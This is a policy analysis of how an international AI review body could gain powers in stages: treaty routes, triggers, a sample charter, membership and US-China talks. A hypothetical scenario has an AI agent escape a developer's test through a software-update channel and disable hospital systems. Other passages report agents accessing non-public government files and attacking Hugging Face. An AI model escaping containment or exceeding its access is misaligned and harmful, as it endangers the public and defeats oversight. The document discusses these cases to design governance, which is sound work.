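The founders of an AI body could put its later powers in the first treaty or leave them for later negotiations. Suppose the body would grow in three stages, each requiring a new treaty with an 80 per cent chance of success. All three would succeed about 51 per cent of the time, so a single treaty covering everything would be more likely to produce the full body only if its chance of success were above 51 per cent. If the single treaty failed, there would be no body, whereas the staged approach would produce at least an advisory one 80 per cent of the time. The single treaty therefore makes sense mainly for people who think an advisory body is of little use.

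Early agreement also helps because governments may accept a rule more readily before they know whom it will hurt. Once a country has a clear lead in AI, or a developer has spent $50 billion on a data centre, those who would lose from giving the body a new power will know who they are and will organise against it.

But early negotiators know less than later ones. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave the International Seabed Authority detailed powers over an industry that did not yet exist, including limits on production and duties to transfer technology. Most industrial countries stayed out until the 1994 agreement removed or weakened those rules. A treaty written in 2023 might have set its threshold at 10²⁴ operations, the example Trager and colleagues gave, which is far below the number used in today's largest training runs.

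States can also include a power in a treaty but leave it inactive. The 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court listed the crime of aggression but postponed the court's power to try it until the parties had agreed on a definition. They agreed on one in 2010 and activated the power in 2018, with large exemptions. The court has not yet tried anyone for aggression. Including the power in the original treaty kept the subject on the agenda for 20 years but saved little time.

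For AI, a narrower version would probably be best. The first treaty would create the duties to submit a plan and observe a standstill, and allow thresholds and deadlines to be adjusted. It would also describe one later power in full, such as refusing a project whose developer has left a serious security finding unresolved, and state which vote would activate it. National parliaments would then know the limits of what they were agreeing to. Opponents might still treat the inactive power as if it were already in use. If there were enough of them to block the treaty, negotiators would do better to leave the power to a separate protocol.

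### What national constitutions allow

Countries must approve each new treaty commitment through their own procedures, and the American procedure is especially demanding. The Senate must consent to a treaty by two thirds of those voting, so 34 of its 100 members can always block one. It approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in 1988, but the protocol's 2016 amendment by 69 to 27, only five votes more than necessary. If an AI body gained power through a series of protocols, its supporters would have to win a two-thirds Senate vote for each one.

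US presidents can avoid the Senate's treaty procedure by making an executive agreement, either with ordinary majorities in both houses or on their own authority. The second kind is fragile, as the 2015 Paris climate agreement shows. Negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in a key sentence on emission targets so that President Obama could join without a Senate vote, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again. An agreement of this kind would suit an advisory body because a president could join quickly, but developers and other governments could not count on the United States staying in.

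Adjustments and tacit acceptance raise a different problem, because they let other governments help make rules for Americans after the Senate has voted. A federal appeals court considered this problem in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006). The parties to the Montreal Protocol had decided how much methyl bromide, a pesticide, each country could still use. The Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had broken the conditions of that decision. The court held that the parties' decision was not law that American judges could enforce. Otherwise, it reasoned, Congress would have handed lawmaking to an international body, or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's consent, and either would raise serious constitutional doubts.

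The ruling concerned only a decision on exemptions. Congress treated adjustments differently, expressly including them when it defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act. The Act also requires the EPA to speed up its own limits when the parties agree on a faster schedule, so an American company's duty comes from an American agency acting under an American statute.

The Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans whose consular rights it had violated. The Supreme Court agreed that the judgment bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts could not enforce it without legislation from Congress, and Texas executed José Medellín, one of the 51, that August.

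The American statute that implements an AI body's decisions would therefore have to direct a named agency to carry them out and let the developer challenge the agency's orders in court. If Congress let the agency refuse to carry out a decision, American judges would have less reason to worry about the delegation of power to an international body, but every refusal could put the United States in breach of the treaty.

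Other countries also have limits. Germany's constitution allows the transfer of sovereign powers to international organisations, but its Constitutional Court checks that the European Union stays within what the German parliament approved. The court could apply the same check to an AI body. A government that needs a parliamentary vote for every new duty would have to hold that vote before the deadline for tacit acceptance, or object until the vote had taken place.

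### The routes compared

Adjustments by vote have a row of their own because they work so differently from the protocol that created them.

| Route | Speed | Coverage | Right of refusal | Fitness for reviewing AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, then protocol | Two and a half years between the two ozone treaties, plus ratification; may never happen | States that ratify the protocol | Full: a state can stay out of the protocol | Good for adding a power to refuse or stop projects |
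| Adjustment by vote | About eight months from agreement to effect for the first ozone adjustments | All parties to the protocol | Only by leaving the protocol | Good for thresholds and deadlines |
| Tacit acceptance | Usually 18 to 24 months | Every party that does not object | Objection before the deadline, possibly at a cost | Good for the contents of plans and testing methods |
| Voluntary audits made compulsory | About three years at ICAO, ten at IMO | Nearly all members, though a full round of audits takes years | Legally possible but awkward | Good for checking national regulators; developers need a national law |
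| Successive inspection agreements | Decades | Uneven: 144 states have an Additional Protocol and 47 with safeguards agreements do not | Each state decides at each step | Useful for access to data centres, but weak if the United States or China declines |
| Preparatory body | Two months for the test-ban commission | Signatories | Not signing, or not hosting its work | Good for starting voluntary reviews and training staff; cannot bind developers |

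## What should trigger each step, and could the steps come soon enough?

Even if a treaty fully describes a power that the body will gain later, the drafters still have to decide when that power begins. They could set a date, or they could tie the start to an event that somebody has to measure, confirm or vote on. Most of the people able to do that have a stake in when the power takes effect.

### Six possible triggers

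| Trigger | Who measures it | How someone could manipulate it | Likely error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Nobody has to | Developers rush projects through beforehand | Early if the body is unprepared, late if AI advances faster than the drafters expected |
| A capability threshold | National institutes or non-profit testers | Developers withhold systems or evidence | Late, because testing takes months |
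| A serious incident | The developer, the victim or investigators | Developers play it down; rivals exaggerate it | Late, because the damage comes first |
| Proven ability to verify | Auditors who test the body | The body picks easy tests; states refuse access | Late, but unlikely to empower incompetent reviewers |
| Enough members | The treaty's secretariat | States delay joining to keep the body weak | Early if the members host few projects |
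| A vote | The parties | Governments trade votes or stay away | Late if a minority can block it |

A date is the hardest trigger to dispute, because nobody has to produce evidence that it has been met. But developers could start their largest training runs the day before, so the new power should also cover runs already under way.

METR's work at Anthropic this autumn shows how difficult a capability trigger would be to apply. Its researchers spent 11 weeks there measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Suppose a treaty gave the review body a new power once progress reached twice its earlier pace. The best estimate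 would be at the threshold, and the range would allow one side to argue that progress had reached it and the other to argue that it had not.

After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders could not easily check her conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it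 needs.

The result also depended on which models the testers saw. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's comparable figure was 1.9, because it included models that Anthropic had not released. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could withhold its best system from the testers. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, 85 days passed between METR's first day of access and publication.

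An incident is easier to notice, but some dangers come before any incident. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a November paper by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone has committed an offence. Establishing an incident's severity can also take time. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, but a government review later found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. A trigger based on the first reports might have given the body new powers that the review's findings would not have justified.

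Incidents make governments more willing to act. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, governments should agree beforehand on which steps a crisis would trigger. The July attack on Hugging Face led to several declarations but no binding international duty.

Capability tests and incidents indicate how dangerous AI has become, but not how competent the reviewers are. Auditors could test the reviewers by asking willing developers to submit ten plans, each with one deliberate false statement, and requiring the reviewers to find at least eight. Reviewers who normally catch 90 per cent of such statements would pass about 93 per cent of the time. Those who catch only 60 per cent would still pass 17 per cent of the time, but would pass two tests in a row only 3 per cent of the time. The auditors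 should come from outside the body, since it would gain power by passing. Refusals of access should not count against the body, or a hostile government could keep it weak by refusing.

Membership is easy to count, but even a large membership may host few projects. As with entry into force, a minimum share of frontier computing power would be a better measure, though it could let one large state delay the next stage by staying out. A vote is the only trigger that can reflect things the drafters did not foresee.

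### Automatic triggers and confirmation

An automatic trigger takes effect without a further decision. The UN Security Council included one in its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. If a participant in the nuclear deal complained of serious non-compliance, earlier sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's allies could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic trigger can therefore keep opponents from vetoing a measure, but they may still refuse to accept it.

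Anthropic's draft bill for the US Congress instead relies on several bodies to confirm the danger. According to Truthout, independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would determine whether a model posed the risk the bill requires, only that department could bring the case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. If each of the three recognised a real danger 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, they would halt 73 per cent of dangerous models. If each also wrongly saw danger in 20 per cent of safe models, they would halt fewer than 1 per cent of safe models. Requiring all three to agree therefore prevents most mistaken halts, but it also misses more of the dangerous models than a single body would.

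Automatic triggers suit powers, such as a standstill, that do little harm if they begin too early. An order to stop a running project should require confirmation, but those who confirm it need a deadline, and the treaty should specify what happens if they miss it.

### Finke's study of how limits should end

In July 2026 Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich published *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which examines the opposite problem of when an agreement should relax its limits on AI. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train a model, and that some weaker states remain outside the agreement.

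He surveyed eight cases. Six are about weapons: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the later Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, on strategic arms and on missile defences. The other two are the Paris climate agreement and the two ozone treaties, which he counts as one. None specifies an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Mostly they specify how a dissatisfied state may leave.

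Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limits by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- accuracy, or whether the condition reflects a real fall in risk even when companies try to game it;
- preservation of sovereignty, or whether a state can still get out if its own assessment changes;
- verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition holds;
- precedent in earlier treaties.

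No condition does well on all four criteria. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy. Progress in safety research and in society's resilience is the most accurate condition but has little precedent. An absence of AI incidents would be weak evidence that larger systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident.

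Finke therefore recommends a fixed five-year period, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption, and the parties would have to accept them. If the parties could not agree by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He does not grade this approach for accuracy or verifiability, because both depend on conditions that nobody has written yet. So it is not yet known how well his recommendation meets the criterion he considers most important.

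A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. If a state outside the agreement started building one, the parties would have time to respond before it caught up. He cites a study of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent of which had notice periods of about that length or shorter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to help certify that it could not build dangerous systems after leaving. That would give the other parties more protection, but a government that feared a rival outside the treaty might break the treaty rather than wait.

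Some of this applies to a body that gains powers. Its founders could also leave conditions to be written later, when they know more. But the body would then be writing the conditions for its own growth, so Finke's requirement that the parties accept them becomes more important. Four months' notice would also work fairly well, because Quillon's run takes 100 days and would end while its home state was still bound.

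Under Finke's proposal, the limits apply from the first day, and a deadlock after five years could end them. If a body that starts with advice needed a vote to gain binding powers, a deadlock would leave it unable to stop anything. A company that wants existing limits relaxed will hide incidents to show that AI is safe. If incidents could trigger an advisory body's binding powers, a company that wants a weak body will also hide them, but supporters of a stronger body might exaggerate them. Five years, as in Finke's proposal, would also be a long time to rely on advice alone.

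### AI's pace against treaty time

METR measures AI progress with *time horizons*. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines them as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a system is expected to complete with a given reliability, such as 50 or 80 per cent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from Britain's AISI, calculates that METR's 80 per cent horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is included. For its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, down from 8 months in November 2025.

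If the horizon doubles every four months, the length of task doubles three times in a year, growing by a factor of 8. Over *m* months it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4). The table applies this formula to the time that some treaty procedures have taken, and repeats the calculation with the slower estimate of one doubling every eight months.

| Procedure | Time taken | Growth at one doubling every 4 months | Growth at one doubling every 8 months |
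|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning treaty after Chernobyl, from accident to entry into force | 6 months | 3 times | 1.7 times |
| First ozone adjustments, from agreement to effect | 8 months | 4 times | 2 times |
| Shortest usual route for a shipping amendment | 18 months | 23 times | 5 times |
| Ozone convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 months | 181 times | 13 times |
| Voluntary to compulsory aviation audits | 36 months | 512 times | 23 times |

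These figures compare two speeds and do not predict what AI will be able to do in three years. The British institute also says its fitted curve is not a prediction. Its test suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and recent models complete nearly all of them, so the suite can hardly measure more capable models.

METR's estimates have similar problems. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake had reduced recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. If horizons double every four months, that is less than six weeks of progress. More worryingly, the results depend increasingly on how researchers analyse them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's new tests include work that requires judgment, such as designing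 an evaluation. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real work than the benchmarks suggest. At 80 per cent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

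OpenAI's own figures support what he says about the level but are less clear about the growth. This autumn its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks this autumn than on tasks half as long in March. This suggests that the length of task they can complete at low reliability doubled at least once in about seven months, although OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

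Even the slower rate would be fast compared with diplomacy. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Guterres wants states to establish his framework by next year. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and noted that governments had just extended their talks on autonomous weapons to 2028. Those talks began in 2014. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He thinks it is too late to call for a halt, so governments would be negotiating while development continues.

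A review body does not have to grow as fast as AI does. A duty to submit a plan and a rule that keeps a test system off the internet both remain useful after the horizon has doubled three times. Test questions and thresholds go out of date much sooner, so they need the quicker amendment procedures. The body must have its powers before the dangers they are meant for appear, and nobody knows when that will be.

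### Could governments act sooner?

Emergency powers can be used very quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the UN Security Council passed a resolution requiring every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism. But all five permanent members wanted that resolution, and either the United States or China could veto one about its own AI developers. The resolution also had no end date and is still in force. The World Health Organization's rules are a better model in this respect, because its temporary recommendations in a health emergency expire after three months unless it renews them.

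National governments can also act without waiting for a treaty. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. The order took effect quickly, but it affected far more people than it targeted, and it was unclear how anyone could review the evidence behind it.

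Governments without a frontier developer have power mostly as customers. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to require testing and independent audits for access to their combined markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Mottley told the Barbados summit that her government should be able to switch off what it buys. Such a switch could protect a Barbadian bank from a faulty service but would not stop a training run in California.

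An agreement among a few states could cover more of the frontier. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it took effect in October. But they had already discussed a ban for years, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. France and China did not join, and both tested in the atmosphere afterwards. The United States and China could begin by announcing their largest training runs to each other, and leave out limits that neither could check. Such an agreement would be worth having even if no other state joined, but it would need to specify what happens when a run looks dangerous.

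### A charter in four stages

The illustrative charter below puts all four stages in the first treaty. Its numbers are guesses. Month 0 is when the treaty takes effect.

| Stage | Trigger | Deadline | Appeal | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers must submit plans, and the body gives advice | Month 0 | Advice within 42 days | The developer's reply appears with the advice | The duty lapses after five years unless the parties renew it |
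| 2. Developers must also wait for the review | Month 6, automatically | 42 days, with one extension of 21 | A judge can end an unjustified wait within a week | Back to stage 1 if the body finishes a quarter of its reviews late in one year |
| 3. Projects need approval, and the reviewers' decision stands unless two thirds of the parties overturn it | Month 18, after the reviewers pass two audit exercises | 60 days, after which silence counts as approval | Three judges rule within 30 days | Back to stage 2 after a failed yearly audit; each refusal expires after 60 days unless renewed with new reasons |
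| 4. The body can order a running project to stop | A two-thirds vote, from month 30 | The order lasts up to 60 days | Three judges rule within five days | The power lapses after two years unless the parties renew it |

Stage 1 would already be somewhat useful to Quillon's reviewers. Without a standstill, the company could start training on day 5, as soon as it had submitted a complete plan. The finding would arrive on day 44, 39 days into the run and just before the system started practising programming.

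Proof that AI has become more dangerous should speed up the preparations, so a confirmed capability threshold or serious incident could bring stage 3 forward to month 12. The reviewers would still have to pass both exercises first.

The charter would also need an emergency clause that applied at every stage. If institutes from two countries confirmed the cause of a serious incident, and a judge agreed, the body could order a 14-day halt to any project with the same weakness. It could renew the order once.

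Judges should stay in office until someone replaces them. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments as the old members' terms ended. A state could otherwise disable the AI body's appeals in the same way.

Any party could leave with four months' notice. Conditions the body had attached to a run before the notice expired would apply until that run ended, and the departing state would have to keep enforcing them.

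### A sudden incident

In month 10, while the body is in stage 2, an AI agent disables the appointment systems of 30 hospitals in three countries. For six days nobody knows whose agent it is, so the body can only ask all developers to check their records.

On day 6, Quillon finds that the agent escaped from one of its tests through a channel for software updates. Institutes from two countries confirm this by day 8, and a judge approves an emergency order on day 9. The body searches the plans it has received and finds that two other developers, Harrow and Lindqvist, have the same channel. It orders all three developers to halt the affected projects until day 23.

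Harrow appeals on day 11 with evidence that it closed the channel months ago and forgot to update its plan. The judges release Harrow on day 14. Quillon fixes the problem by day 20, and an engineer from the national institute tests the repair. Lindqvist is not ready on day 23, so the body renews the order until day 37. After that, the body can only give Lindqvist advice, and Lindqvist's home government has to decide whether to keep the project closed.

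Several governments now want stage 3 to begin immediately, but the reviewers have passed only one audit exercise. The auditors hold the second exercise early, the reviewers pass it, and stage 3 begins in month 12 instead of month 18.

### A stalled vote

The parties vote on stage 4 in month 30. Only 24 of the 40 agree, and 27 are needed. Quillon's home government leads the 16 opponents, who argue that the body has already refused two projects without good reason.

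The body stays in stage 3 and can still refuse new projects. If stage 3 had also required a two-thirds vote, the same 24 governments would have been too few to start it. The opponents are 11 votes short of the 27 they would need to overturn a refusal. The parties will vote again in month 36. If the horizon were still doubling every four months, AI systems could complete tasks almost three times as long by then.

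In month 31, Quillon's home government announces that it will withdraw. Quillon has just begun a 100-day run, which remains subject to the body's conditions until it ends. In month 35 the withdrawal takes effect, and Quillon can start its next run without asking the body. By then the remaining parties have had four months to decide whether to keep selling chips to Quillon and buying its products.

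## Who should be members, and how should they decide?

The choice of members affects the body's power over a developer as well as how many projects it can review. When Quillon's home government withdraws, the remaining parties can put pressure on Quillon only if they have something it needs. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold memory chips or the machines that make chips. Forty states that buy AI systems but don't build them could only stop buying, and Quillon might manage without their business.

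### Who joins first

The most open design is a body that any UN member can join. An AI system that attacks hospital networks could harm a patient in Kenya, who has no vote in the country that regulates the system's developer. A finding backed by 150 states would also be harder to dismiss as a rival's attempt to hold back a competitor. The leaders behind September's Call for Control leaned towards this design by asking for an institution within the UN framework (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

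The UN works slowly, though. Its members took 17 months to set up a scientific panel on AI that has no power over anyone. They agreed to create it in September 2024, passed the founding resolution in August 2025 and confirmed its 40 scientists in February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. A universal review body could also begin over American objections, but American developers would then have no duty to send it their plans.

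A smaller group could consist of the states with advanced AI or chip industries. These states have the testers, data centres and suppliers, and a dozen governments can usually agree on a text faster than 193 can. Such a group's rules can also spread far beyond its members. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with 16 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to following its standards, though most of them have no direct vote on those standards.

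Such a group would have difficulty admitting Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, and China would object to its joining as a state. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, which gives drafters a precedent, but negotiating its title might still delay talks on AI by months.

The United States and China could also write an agreement themselves and invite others to join. American and Soviet negotiators submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and it opened for signature the following July. They did the same with the Biological Weapons Convention in August 1971, and it opened in April 1972. Both treaties opened for signature less than a year after the two rivals agreed on a draft, but reaching that agreement had taken much longer.

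The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other governments disliked parts of it. The treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred all other members from acquiring them. In return, the others obtained promises of peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament negotiations. China and France still stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

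| Membership | Coverage of frontier development | Legitimacy | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | Nearly complete with the United States and China, very small without them | High, because the states that bear the risks have a vote | Slow |
| States with advanced AI or chip industries | Most projects if the United States joins; otherwise few projects but some control over chips | Moderate, because most states follow rules they did not write | Faster, unless China or Taiwan stalls the talks |
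| A US-Chinese agreement that others join | Most frontier projects from the first day | Low at first, because the two governments with the most at stake write the rules | Perhaps a year once both agree, which may never happen |

Only the United States and China can bring about the agreement with the best coverage, but other governments need not wait for them. Those governments could found the body with whichever technically advanced states are willing, add elected seats for states without frontier developers, and keep seats open for the United States and China. The case for this order rests mostly on argument. The two Cold War treaties both succeeded, and the failed attempts might suggest a different order.

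### Chips as a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol's negotiators used trade restrictions to persuade states to join. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force in 1989, and stop exporting CFCs to them from 1993. They later banned imports from non-parties of some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid these bans if it obeyed the protocol's limits and sent the parties data to prove it.

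Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. The trade measures probably helped, especially with countries that exported refrigerators or cars, but it is hard to tell how much. In 1990 the parties also created a fund to pay developing countries' costs of giving up CFCs. China and India joined only after that, in 1991 and 1992.

Belfield would use access to advanced chips in a similar way. His International AI Agency would set safeguards and monitor whether states applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. He borrows this combination from nuclear policy, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards.

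The agreement would grow in four phases. Exporting countries would begin with a register that gives each advanced chip its own identity number. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. In the second phase, whoever held a chip would be responsible for its whereabouts, and auditors would check random samples. In the third, new chips would get security features. For example, a chip could answer a coded signal, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. Exporters would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last phase.

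This could be a strong incentive because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot rely on a stockpile. Everyone else would be little affected, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. There would also be few exporters, because the supply chain depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

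Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, and that China could see it as another hostile act. He answers that existing American controls cut China off altogether, whereas his agreement would offer a way back in. That contrast has weakened since he wrote in 2024. China can now buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but has ordered few, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China is trying to build its own supply, but the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, considers that effort many years behind. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

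Belfield expects an agency would probably start with American allies and without China, mainly because of mutual hostility, Chinese anger over the chip controls and fear of espionage. Threatening to withhold chips would do even less to bring in the United States than China, since American companies design most of them. The threat would mainly be useful for stopping developers from moving to a third country to avoid review. The ozone measures could put pressure on more countries because no country could stop the others from making CFC substitutes or refusing to import its refrigerators.

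### The American position

The United States has opposed global institutions for AI all year while accepting some voluntary and bilateral arrangements. At the Delhi summit in February, its delegation rejected global governance of AI but signed the non-binding declaration. It also signed a declaration with India favouring an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Free Malaysia Today reported. Trump again rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September.

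On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, the companies would police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor that reads development plans could still help a later review body if it is allowed to share its conclusions abroad.

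The administration's objections are partly economic. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but would reject rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The administration also objects on security grounds. Bessent told CNBC that the attacks using AI come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. If an international body delayed those laboratories while a rival hid its projects, the United States would give up its lead for nothing. Americans can also fairly ask why foreign governments that they cannot vote out, some with AI companies of their own, should judge American firms.

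Bessent's claim about attacks does not fit this year's best-known incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though he may have meant deliberate attacks. The argument about the lead depends on rivals cheating, because a six-month lead stays at six months if every developer waits 42 days before a large run. Better verification would therefore answer much of this objection. If foreign companies' governments sit on the council, the treaty can limit their grounds for voting against an American project.

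Some American politicians also disagree with the administration. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development urgently and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A treaty would still need votes from many senators who share Trump's view. For now, the administration's conduct suggests that it would rather make a deal with China than join a body in which 190 other states have votes.

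### China's proposals, and the talks in November

China has proposed several international arrangements of its own. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for all countries, whatever their size, to have equal rights to develop AI, and opposed exclusive groups. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, which the United States supported, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

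These proposals favour universal membership and wider access to technology. This suits China, which wants support from developing states and objects to American chip controls. China did not offer in any of them to let foreigners review its developers' plans.

Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September under a mechanism for economic and trade disputes, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Because the dialogue began within trade negotiations, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it.

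After Xi's state visit later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their texts nearly match, but the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council promised it "in November". They also used different names for the dialogue and for the technology. More importantly, neither side specified which incidents would require a message, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

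Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A review body could then adopt a threshold that both governments already apply.

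On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later, and Bessent then announced they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Chinese state news agency reported that Xi spoke more generally about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no mention of the military understanding in the written statements after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work.

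Separately, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed a session of the officials' dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place or whether anyone exchanged testing methods. The only known result from November is therefore an unwritten understanding on military AI, with no known agreement on reviewing civilian projects. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought even September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

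### Seats for the technically advanced

The founders of the IAEA faced a similar problem in the 1950s, because a few states had nuclear technology and many others wanted a say in it. They created a Board of Governors with two kinds of seat. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no member among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. It normally fills 13 seats this way. All members elect the other 22 governments for two-year terms, with a fixed number from each region.

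Most decisions of the IAEA's Board of Governors need only a majority of those voting, and no state has a veto. In June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards duties. China and Russia voted against the resolution, and either could have vetoed the same text in the Security Council.

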